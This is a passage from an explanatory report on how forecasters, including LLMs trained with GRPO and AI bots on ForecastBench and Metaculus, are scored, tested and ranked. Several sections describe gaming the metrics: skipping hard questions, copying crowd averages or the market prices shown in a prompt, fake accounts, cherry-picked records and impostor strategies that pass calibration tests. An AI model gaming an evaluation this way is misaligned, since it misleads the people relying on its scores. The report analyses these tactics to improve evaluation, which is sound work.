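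The cause was the way the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scales rewards. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90%, and the model answers 85% once and 95% once. If the event happens, the 95% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.02. If it doesn't, the 85% forecast is better by 0.18. The second gap is nine times as large but occurs a ninth as often, so without the division, neither forecast has an advantage on average and training doesn't push the model away from 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal. The 95% forecast then scores better nine times in ten and worse by the same margin the tenth time, so the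 model drifts towards certainty.

When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports the same problem with a log-score reward. Models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, while models trained on the same reward with two other algorithms were well calibrated. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. They prove that, for given evidence, subtracting the group's average leaves the training target unchanged, whereas dividing by the standard deviation generally shifts it. On these questions, the shift can also flatten the probabilities or move probability from one answer to another. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who tracked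 only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments. The Brier score depends only on the final number, so it doesn't reward the model for readable reasoning. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, non-English text and missing explanations, which made the problem less common. Their best system used a different algorithm, also without the division, trained on more questions and combined seven forecasts per question. Its Brier score was 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, then a frontier model, and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

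Even with the algorithm corrected, training with different proper scores can produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 yes/no questions with five different proper scores as the reward, and tested each version on 965 more. The five included the spherical score, another standard proper rule, and two beta scores. Beta(2,8) gives extra weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to probabilities near 50%.

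| Reward used in training | Brier score on the test (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rewards helped, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. This is probably because its score hardly changes between forecasts of 2% and 10%, and many of the right answers were low, since fewer than three in ten of the events happened. The Brier and log versions tied on overall accuracy, but by a statistical estimate the Brier version's forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log version's contained less random noise. Most of the comparison rests on one training run per reward, though this difference between Brier and log persisted when the researchers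 repeated those two runs with three random seeds. Someone who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier version, since averaging removes noise, and someone who has to act on a single forecast might prefer the log version. The choice of score also matters for evaluation. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* compares many proper rules on forecasts of world events and finds that the conclusions vary greatly from one rule to another.

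Errors in the recorded outcomes cause a further distortion, whichever proper score is used. Suppose that 5% of recorded answers, chosen at random, are reversed. An event with a 1% chance of happening then has a 5.9% chance of being recorded as a "yes", so 5.9% is the best report under any proper score. Paleka and colleagues calculate that, at this error rate and with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better average log score than one who always reports the true probability. A model trained on such a record would learn to hedge, and would look underconfident when checked against the true outcomes.

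## Passing a forecasting test without knowing anything

A score shows which of two forecasters did better, but someone about to pay for forecasts often wants to know whether a forecaster knows anything at all. Pomatto (2021) describes the two people a pass-or-fail test should tell apart. A true expert knows the probabilities that govern the events and reports them honestly. An impostor knows nothing about the events but knows the test and plans the reports to pass it. Since the 1990s, economists have asked whether any such test can accept every true expert and still reject the impostor. No test can do this if the tester sees only the forecasts and the outcomes and has to decide after a fixed number of days.

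### Calibration without knowledge

Someone who reports the true probabilities will pass a calibration test in the long run, but so will someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every day. In an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, another always says 50%, and both are calibrated.

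A person who always says 50% has to know the climate to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomize doesn't need even that knowledge to get as close as they like to perfect calibration on any sequence of wet and dry days. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

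The forecaster has to randomize because an adversary can work out a fixed rule's forecasts in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Rain then follows every low forecast, and dry weather follows every high one, so the forecasts are badly calibrated. If the forecaster draws each forecast at random, the adversary has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast.

*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives a simple test and a recipe for passing it without knowing anything about the weather. The tester counts a miss when it rains after a forecast below 50% or stays dry after a forecast of 50% or more, and counts all remaining days as hits. The forecaster fails if, after many days, misses exceed hits by more than a set share of the days. The impostor uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%, and tracks how far misses exceed hits for each.

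Suppose this excess is 2 for the 25% forecast and 6 for the 75% forecast. The impostor says 25% with probability 6/8 and 75% with probability 2/8, so the forecast with the worse record comes up less often. If it rains, the excess of 2 grows by one with probability 3/4, and the excess of 6 shrinks by one with probability 1/4. Weighted by the size of each excess, these changes cancel, since 2 × 3/4 = 6 × 1/4, and they also cancel if it stays dry. The sum of the squares of the two excesses therefore rises by at most one a day on average. After 10,000 days, a typical excess is no more than about 100, or 1% of the days, so given enough days the impostor passes whatever the weather.

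### One strategy against every sequence

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. He considered any test that passes the truth, meaning that someone who reports the real probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. He treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the weather and tries to make the forecaster fail.

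1. Nature chooses a probability distribution over all possible sequences of wet and dry days.
2. If the forecaster knew that distribution, they could work out the real probability of rain each day and report it. Because the test passes the truth, they would pass with a probability of, say, 95%.
3. So for every distribution that nature might choose, the forecaster has a reply that passes with 95% probability.
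4. By the minimax theorem, a result from game theory that goes back to John von Neumann, the forecaster then also has a single randomized strategy that passes with 95% probability against every distribution.
5. Nature's options include picking one particular sequence for certain. The strategy therefore passes with 95% probability on every sequence, and the forecaster can adopt it without knowing anything about the weather.

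Step 4 goes from "every opponent strategy has a good reply" to "one reply is good against every opponent strategy." This swap is valid in games of this type because the players can randomize. It isn't valid in general, just as every lock having a key doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. Suppose an opponent hides a coin in one hand. Whatever probabilities the opponent uses, guessing the likelier hand is right at least half the time. Guessing left or right with equal odds is right half the time against every opponent, which no fixed guess could guarantee.

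Hart applied the same argument to calibration and worked out how many days the forecaster needs. After 1,000 days, the forecaster can keep the expected gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, averaged over all days, to at most 10 percentage points. A million days are enough to reduce it to 1 point. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but researchers have also found simple procedures for achieving calibration. In 2008, Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that uses an infinite record of forecasts and outcomes, so the tester generally gains nothing by watching forever.

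An impostor can pass the test because the test is fair to experts. Every true expert has to pass, so step 2 always supplies a winning reply. To prevent impostors from passing, the tester has to give something up.

### Ways to keep the impostor out

The tester could ask for more than a daily forecast. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), the expert must hand over a complete theory before the first day, stating the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never happen. The tester has a fixed list of sequences, such as all those that are dry from some day onwards. For each sequence, the tester picks a day so late that, according to the theory, it is almost impossible for the weather to match the sequence until then and depart from it later. Roughly speaking, the theory fails if this happens anyway, however strictly the tester defines "almost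 impossible". The true theory passes, because the tester chooses the days so that the combined probability of all these events is practically zero.

An impostor can still draw a theory at random, but the list is the same for every theory. Weather that follows a listed sequence for long enough and then departs from it will therefore be unexpected under nearly all the theories the impostor might have drawn. For any way of drawing theories, there are sequences on which the impostor is certain to fail.

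Human forecasters don't produce theories this complete. A forecasting program comes closer, since a tester who has the program can run it on invented histories. The guarantee is still weak, because Olszewski and Sandroni prove only that no impostor can be sure of passing. They don't claim that an impostor is likely to fail, or that a theory resembles the truth if it passes.

The tester can also rule out most theories in advance. Suppose everyone knows that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, but not what that chance is. The tester can require the forecaster to give the same number every day and compare it with the long-run frequency. An impostor who has to name the number on the first day can only guess. The minimax argument fails here because a coin toss could decide whether the chance of rain is 30% or 60%, and no single number is a safe forecast for both.

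This way out depends heavily on the exact assumption. In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) make a slightly weaker one, that the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Experts may then be unsure of the chance of rain themselves and revise their forecasts as they learn, which is enough to let the impostor pass any test that ends after a finite number of days. Sandroni and Shmaya do construct a test that screens out the impostor, but it needs an infinite record. Few people would make either assumption about elections or wars.

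Testers can also compare experts with each other. According to Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, earlier work had found that a comparison is likely to identify the true expert if the tester knows that one of the candidates is informed. Otherwise, two impostors can both pass. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays each expert the rival's Brier score minus their own, plus a small bonus. Suppose an impostor thinks that the chance of rain could be anything from 20% to 80%. The safest report is 50%, but if the true chance is 20% or 80% and the rival knows it, the impostor's expected Brier score is 0.3², or 0.09, worse than the rival's. With a bonus of 0.05, the impostor then loses 0.04 on average, while a true expert gains at least 0.05 on average against any rival. The contract therefore deters impostors who judge an offer by its worst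 case, but not two impostors who agree to give identical forecasts, since each would still collect the bonus.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) study contracts for a single expert in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*. They prove that if expertise consists only of what someone already knows, any contract acceptable to every expert also attracts every impostor. The result changes if experts can learn more after signing. Suppose a clinical trial has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, depending on which theory of the treatment is right. A contract pays a forecaster $35 to name the less likely result, but the forecaster must pay back $80 if that result happens. An impostor who finds the two theories equally plausible will pay the penalty half the time and lose $5 on average. An expert with the same beliefs can run a $2 pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four. By naming the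 result the study makes less likely, the expert pays the penalty only 3/8 of the time and gains $3 on average after paying for the study.

Even this contract attracts some impostors, because one who feels sure of either theory expects to gain $15 by signing. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all impostors, whatever they believe. The contract also needs a penalty large enough that the benefit of research exceeds its cost.

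### Making the trick hard to compute

Sandroni's proof places no limit on how much computation the impostor's strategy takes. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test that takes advantage of this. The tester reads the wet and dry days as ones and zeros and checks whether they spell out a number followed by its prime factors. If they don't, the forecaster passes. If they do, the tester checks what probability the forecaster gave those factors once the number was known, and fails anyone who gave them less than, say, 1%. A true expert rarely fails, because something that really has less than a 1% chance rarely happens.

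To be safe on every sequence, an impostor has to give a probability of at least 1% to the correct factors of every number. Anyone could then use the impostor to factor numbers by drawing guesses from the forecasts and multiplying each one out until one is right, which takes about a hundred draws on average. Many commercial encryption schemes assume that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. But the tester only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, which is quick. In a second test, Fortnow and Vohra replace factoring with a class of problems that includes many harder ones.

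This defence gives little protection against a very capable producer. Rainfall and election results don't contain factorizations, so an impostor who can't factor anything still passes on ordinary data. Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs need complicated distributions of nature. They show that every efficient impostor fails on some conceivable sequence, but a tester needs the impostor to fail on the sequence that actually happens. Calibration tests offer no computational protection, because, as Hu and Shmaya note, researchers have already found a fast algorithm that passes each of them without knowledge.

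Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, a somewhat slower test exists that no forecaster within the limit can be sure of passing without knowing anything. This helps a tester who has more computing power than the forecaster, but people who check advanced AI systems may well have less. Hu and Shmaya avoid this problem with a single test that the tester can run quickly and that no computer program can reliably fool, however long the program runs. For every possible forecasting program, the test includes a sequence of outcomes that the program considers very unlikely. But the test has no fixed end. If the tester has to stop after a set number of days, some program can fool the test, and an impostor can find that program by trying a finite list of strategies on every possible sequence. The number of sequences doubles each day, so this search soon becomes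 impractical, but the fast algorithms for calibration show that shortcuts can exist.

### What the Brier score adds

Sandroni's argument applies only to tests that true experts pass whatever the real probabilities are. No useful fixed Brier score meets that condition, so these results don't mean that an ignorant forecaster can earn a good one. If rain is as random as a fair coin, even someone who knows this scores 0.25, and a tester who required 0.20 or lower would reject an expert. The tester could instead check whether the score is about as good as the forecaster's own probabilities imply. A true expert would pass that test, so an impostor can pass it too. For example, someone who always says 50% should expect a score of 0.25 and gets exactly that.

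A forecaster's average Brier score has three parts, and ignorance affects only one of them in a way that planning can't repair. Group the days by forecast. Out of n days, suppose the forecaster said q_k on n_k of them, and it rained on a share o_k of those days and on a share o of all days. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error, the squared gap between the forecasts and what happened. The second is discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. Better discrimination lowers the score. The last term, base uncertainty, depends only on how often it rained, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days. Foster and Hart combine the last two terms into a "refinement" score.

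*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives a ten-day example in which it rains on five days, and each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, a vague one says 60% or 40%, and an extreme one says 100% or 0%. The table splits their Brier scores into the three parts and adds a forecaster who always says 50%.

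| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Vague (60% or 40%) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Extreme (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. The extreme forecaster is the only one who fails Jain and Perchet's calibration test, yet scores better than the vague forecaster, who passes it. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who always says 30% also has no calibration error and no discrimination. They score 0.21, which is better than the vague forecaster's 0.24, but only because rain in that town is easier to predict. It is therefore fair to compare Brier scores only between people who forecast the same events.

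Calibration error is also easy to remove. Changing the extreme forecaster's 100% to 80% and 0% to 20% lowers the score to 0.16, the same as the truthful forecaster's. This correction uses hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that a similar one works in real time, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same forecast. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the original calibration error. It requires only the past record and no knowledge of weather, but it can't separate wet days from dry ones that got the same forecast. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. For the same reason, the 30 to 40% improvement in calibration that Afifi and colleagues measured after training on Polymarket questions doesn't by itself show that training gave their model more information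 about the world.

Switching to a different proper scoring rule doesn't make calibration better evidence of knowledge. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that every proper score splits into calibration and refinement in the same way. They also prove that a method that guarantees calibration under the Brier score guarantees it under every other proper score with limited penalties. This result doesn't cover the log score, whose penalties are unlimited.

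Calibration is still valuable to someone who has to act on the forecasts. Jain and Perchet show that a person who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast does at least as well, in the long run, as they would have by sticking to the single action that turned out best. But a true expert can stay calibrated while withholding information. Suppose a stock has an 80% chance of beating the market on half of all days and a 40% chance on the other half, and a client buys whenever the forecast is above 50%. An analyst who earns a commission on each purchase can say 60% every day. The forecasts are calibrated, but the client buys every day, including the days when the analyst knows the stock will probably do worse than the market.

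## Who chooses the questions, and which ones count

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, forecasters expect their best score on each question when they report honestly, but their average also depends on which questions they answer. Suppose two forecasters know and report the exact probability of every event they are asked about. The first answers only questions about events with a 95% chance, and the second only questions about events with a 50% chance. Someone who reports a true probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), so the first averages 0.0475 and the second 0.25. Paleka and colleagues use these numbers to warn against comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions.

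Among real language models, that second influence can be much larger than the first. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%, though seven models are too few to estimate the smaller figure precisely. The differences between questions cancel out of the ranking when all the models answer the same ones, but otherwise a model given a slightly easier set can rank above a more skilled one.

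### Skipping questions and hiding failures

Sempere and Lawsen worked out which questions a forecaster should avoid to protect a low average Brier score. Someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, because even a forecaster who knows the probability exactly should expect to score worse than 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) on it. Any forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to score worse than 0.16, since it misses by more than 0.4 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who follows this strategy will have an excellent record but will make no forecasts about close elections.

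Selection can also happen after the outcomes are known. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, on average one will get all ten right, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Someone who sees only the winner's record would calculate that the chance of guessing that well was 1 in 1,024. The calculation is correct but misleading, because it leaves out the other 1,023 people. A single person can get the same effect by running many accounts, or many versions of a model, and showing only the best one.

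Forecasters who mention only their best results do something similar. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that counting only top-ten finishes rewards overconfidence, because bad finishes don't count against the forecaster. Its writer recalls doing well on a dozen questions, many of which they had put at about 20% when the crowd said 40%. None of the events happened. Even if the right probability was 20% for all twelve and the events were unrelated, the chance that none would happen was only 7%.

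Public leaderboards face this problem on a larger scale. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 new questions every two weeks, half of them from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries against the market price on those questions. After a correction for running 527 tests at once, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better: a system from the company Cassi AI and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. About 90 entries were close enough to the price that their true advantage might have been zero, and luck alone would make about two of 90 appear significantly better.

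Dominus still takes the superforecasters and Cassi seriously because other people had singled them out before the test. That reason is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference group from the start, than for Cassi, which had attracted attention by topping the leaderboard.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Outside tournaments, people often look at a forecast only because a disaster has happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were later cleared. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after disasters can make a good forecaster look worse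 than one who always predicts disaster.

If a river has a 5% chance of flooding each spring, an honest forecaster says 5% every year, while an alarmist might say 100%. If officials review the forecasts only after floods, the honest forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.9025 and the alarmist gets a perfect 0. Over all springs, the honest forecaster averages 0.0475 and the alarmist averages 0.95.

A milder bias in which cases are reviewed also rewards exaggeration. Suppose officials review every flood but only one dry spring in ten. A forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 5% then expects 5 floods for every 9.5 dry springs among the reviewed cases, so reporting about 34% gives the best expected score. The Brier score is still proper for the reviewed cases, but those cases are not representative of future springs.

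Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with quantities instead of yes/no events. An ideal forecaster used all available information, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to the ideal forecast, a huge overstatement when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. The reversal disappears when events are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts most disasters.

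Sorting past forecasts by outcome is enough to mislead, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). If a shop manager checks the demand forecasts only for days when strawberries sold out by midday, the forecasts will look too low even if they were calibrated. Sorting by forecast instead is safe, for example by taking every spring with a 5% forecast chance of flooding and counting the floods.

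People who care mainly about floods can use a score that concentrates on high water. One such score measures, for every day, how well the forecast predicted whether the river would pass each level above the flood mark. It leaves out errors about ordinary levels but still penalizes false alarms on quiet days. Under this score, Lerch and colleagues found the extremist back in last place, with a penalty of 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the ideal forecaster. In further simulations, however, such scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling a correct forecast from a flawed one.

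### Comparing forecasters on the same question

The simplest way to stop forecasters from picking easy questions is to give everyone the same list and penalize missing answers. ForecastBench lists only models that have answered at least 95% of their questions, and it fills in 50% for any missing forecast. But a list can't be reused once the answers are known, so a model released next year can't take this year's test. Human volunteers also rarely have time to answer every question.

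Organisers can instead compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines its peer score in this way, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for a forecast at a single moment:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave it. A forecaster who said 80% when the others' mean was 60% gets 29 points. On a question such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, everyone says 99.9% and gets 0.

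In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain used this example to explain why Metaculus based its tournaments on peer scores. Five sunrise questions would raise a typical good forecaster's total baseline score, which compares forecasts with an even spread of probability, from 1,200 to 1,700. The same forecaster's total peer score would stay at 600. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) makes a similar correction to the Brier score by subtracting the average score on each question.

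Relative scores don't remove the incentive to choose questions selectively, because some offer more room to beat the crowd than others. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen, the forecaster's Brier score can be only 0.0025 better than the crowd's. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by around 0.05, so this perfect forecast would worsen a good forecaster's average. Skipping such questions may do no harm if it leaves more time for those where research helps. A more serious abuse is to enter bad forecasts from fake accounts, which makes the real account look better by comparison.

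### Averages reward luck, and sums reward volume

Metaculus tried several ways of ranking users by peer score. When it ranked them by their average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40, because luck has more influence on short records. The site settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero to any shorter record until it reaches 40. Someone who averages 50 points on four questions is therefore ranked with an average of 5. Metaculus acknowledges that this still gives strategic users a reason to avoid questions that might lower their average.

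Metaculus ranks entrants in its tournaments for AI systems by the sum of their peer scores, which puts bots that answer few questions at a disadvantage. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Two bots had averages that would have put them in the top five, but futuresearch answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, for a total of 5,442. The same average over 51 questions would have come to about 960. Ranking by sums doesn't show whether the two bots were as good as their averages or merely lucky.

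Summed scores have the opposite weakness, because a mediocre forecaster can rank higher by answering more questions than others. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 participants in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. Only 54 participants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them.

Summing relative scores also rewards people who copy the crowd. Suppose two forecasters say 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, enters the average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the copier gets 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their average is 0.20 and the copier gets 0.16. Either way, the copier beats their average by 0.04. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average never does worse than leaving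 the question blank, and a similar argument applies to the peer score. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for the first two or three days of most questions, which makes copying harder only during that time.

AI models also copy market prices. On ForecastBench, many entrants see a market price with each market question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. For a time, this was enough to make it the best AI model on those questions.

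### Adjusting for difficulty

A peer score requires other people who answered the same question, whereas ForecastBench tries to compare forecasters who have no questions in common. It estimates how difficult each question was and subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's Brier score. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's price. For questions generated from data series, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from the results of many entrants. A Brier score of 0.20 on a question where the market scored 0.30 therefore counts as better than a score of 0.05 where the market scored 0.04.

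This adjustment also exposes copying, since a copied price earns no credit beyond the market's. Dominus calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. In the Institute's own simulations, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

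When two forecasters have no questions in common, they can only be compared through others who share questions with each of them. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common with them, so Bastani and colleagues describe that comparison as fully extrapolated through intermediate models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, includes the caveat that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, argues that such claims remain hypotheses until people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute evidently also saw the need for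 a new comparison, since it announced another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The adjustment also depends on the mix of questions. When the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average entrant's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so the average entrant looks better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market. Dominus found that this would change the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006, compared with their 0.0173 advantage over the market. The published index was less stable, falling from 80.3 to 75.6 for the superforecasters between April and August 2026. Their forecasts were two years old and couldn't change, but the index's scale depends on the average difficulty of all questions, and the newer ones were harder.

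### Letting software write the questions

A forecaster has less room to choose if somebody else writes many questions and requires an answer to each. Writing them by hand is slow, so Bosse and colleagues used AI agents. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and one agent proposed up to seven rough questions for each. Another agent added precise resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 candidates. Further agents rated each candidate for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could settle it. The researchers kept only candidates with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled these questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was used when they disagreed.

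The expert who checked 100 of these questions by hand decided that 3 should be annulled. Two relied on sources that never published the required data, and the third failed because a US government shutdown stopped data collection. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, which they compare favourably with the roughly 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But with only 100 questions checked, the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

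The system was also poor at recognising its own bad questions. It annulled only 5 of the 1,499, whereas a rate of 3.9% would mean about 58, so about 50 questions probably received a "yes" or "no" that they shouldn't have. The overall error rate in the recorded answers was about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Questions written in bulk can contain patterns too. About 71% of these resolved as "no". Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as "no", since such institutions are slow. A forecaster who has noticed this will do well on those questions without studying the institutions. But someone who knew only the overall share of "yes" answers would get a Brier score of about 0.21. The best model did better, at 0.134, so matching it takes more than knowing that share.

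### Questions without a clean answer

The repairs so far all apply to questions that somebody was able to settle. Bosse and colleagues kept a candidate question only if the checking agent was very certain that an AI agent could find the answer. Agents still struggled with remaining questions that required them to search a database or establish that an obscure event had not happened, such as the publication of a tender to extend the Blue-Raman undersea cable to East Africa. A stricter filter would have reduced the errors but made the test less like an analyst's work.

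Question writers make the same trade-off by hand. Metaculus prefers asking about the annual *Freedom in the World* score to asking when the United States will collapse. The score is easy to look up, but it could decline for decades without a collapse. The selection narrows further because only resolved questions can be scored. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that ForecastBench's resolved questions were weighted towards the shortest time horizons. About half of its resolved market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so market participants already considered them nearly settled.

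Hatch says no leaderboard measures how well anyone chooses questions that inform real decisions. Bosse and colleagues include choosing such questions among their goals, since they want performance on a question set to indicate performance on real forecasting tasks, but that is hard to verify. A minister may need to know whether sanctions will change how Venezuela's government behaves. The nearest question in Bosse and colleagues' set is whether the US Treasury will add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists by the end of 2025. Skill at the second question may carry over to the first, but nobody can measure how much without an agreed outcome for the first.

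## How many forecasts and how long a wait a verdict takes

A single outcome, even an undisputed one, is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. In September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while the market's odds were in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presents this as superforecasters beating the market. But if the true chance was 92%, a forecast of 100% would still have outscored a forecast of 92% in 92 cases out of 100. The cut was only about 9% more likely if the superforecasters were right than if the market was. Luck would become an implausible explanation only after 36 such successes in a row, which would have just under a 5% chance of happening if the true chance was 92% each time. The Fed normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so that would take at least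 four and a half years.

### Counting the questions

To compare two forecasters, give both the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel, and take the difference between their scores on each one. Let δ be the average difference that an endless supply of questions would reveal, and σ the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. After n unrelated questions, luck typically moves the observed average by about σ/√n. By convention, testers call a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 times this amount, because two equally good forecasters would differ by that much only 5% of the time. Testers usually also want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, known as 80% power. For that, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times σ/√n, which gives

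n = (2.8σ/δ)²

Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When an event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07. When it doesn't, the second's is better by 0.13. The first forecaster's average advantage is therefore 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.092, and a tester needs about 660 questions to detect it. If the second forecaster says 65% instead, the tester needs about 2,600.

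Metaculus ran a comparison of this kind from January to April 2026. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters, picked by the site for their track records, answered the same 99 questions as a team of ten bots. The bots were selected for their results on the tournament's other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't have helped them qualify. The bot team's score on each question was its peer score, with the professionals' team as the only other forecaster.

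The bots averaged −1.25 points, which is what they would get by giving the right answer a 60% chance each time the professionals gave it 60.8%. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would therefore take roughly 1,600 questions. At about 100 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, collecting them would take more than five years. With 99 questions, the smallest gap Metaculus had an 80% chance of detecting was about five points.

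| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

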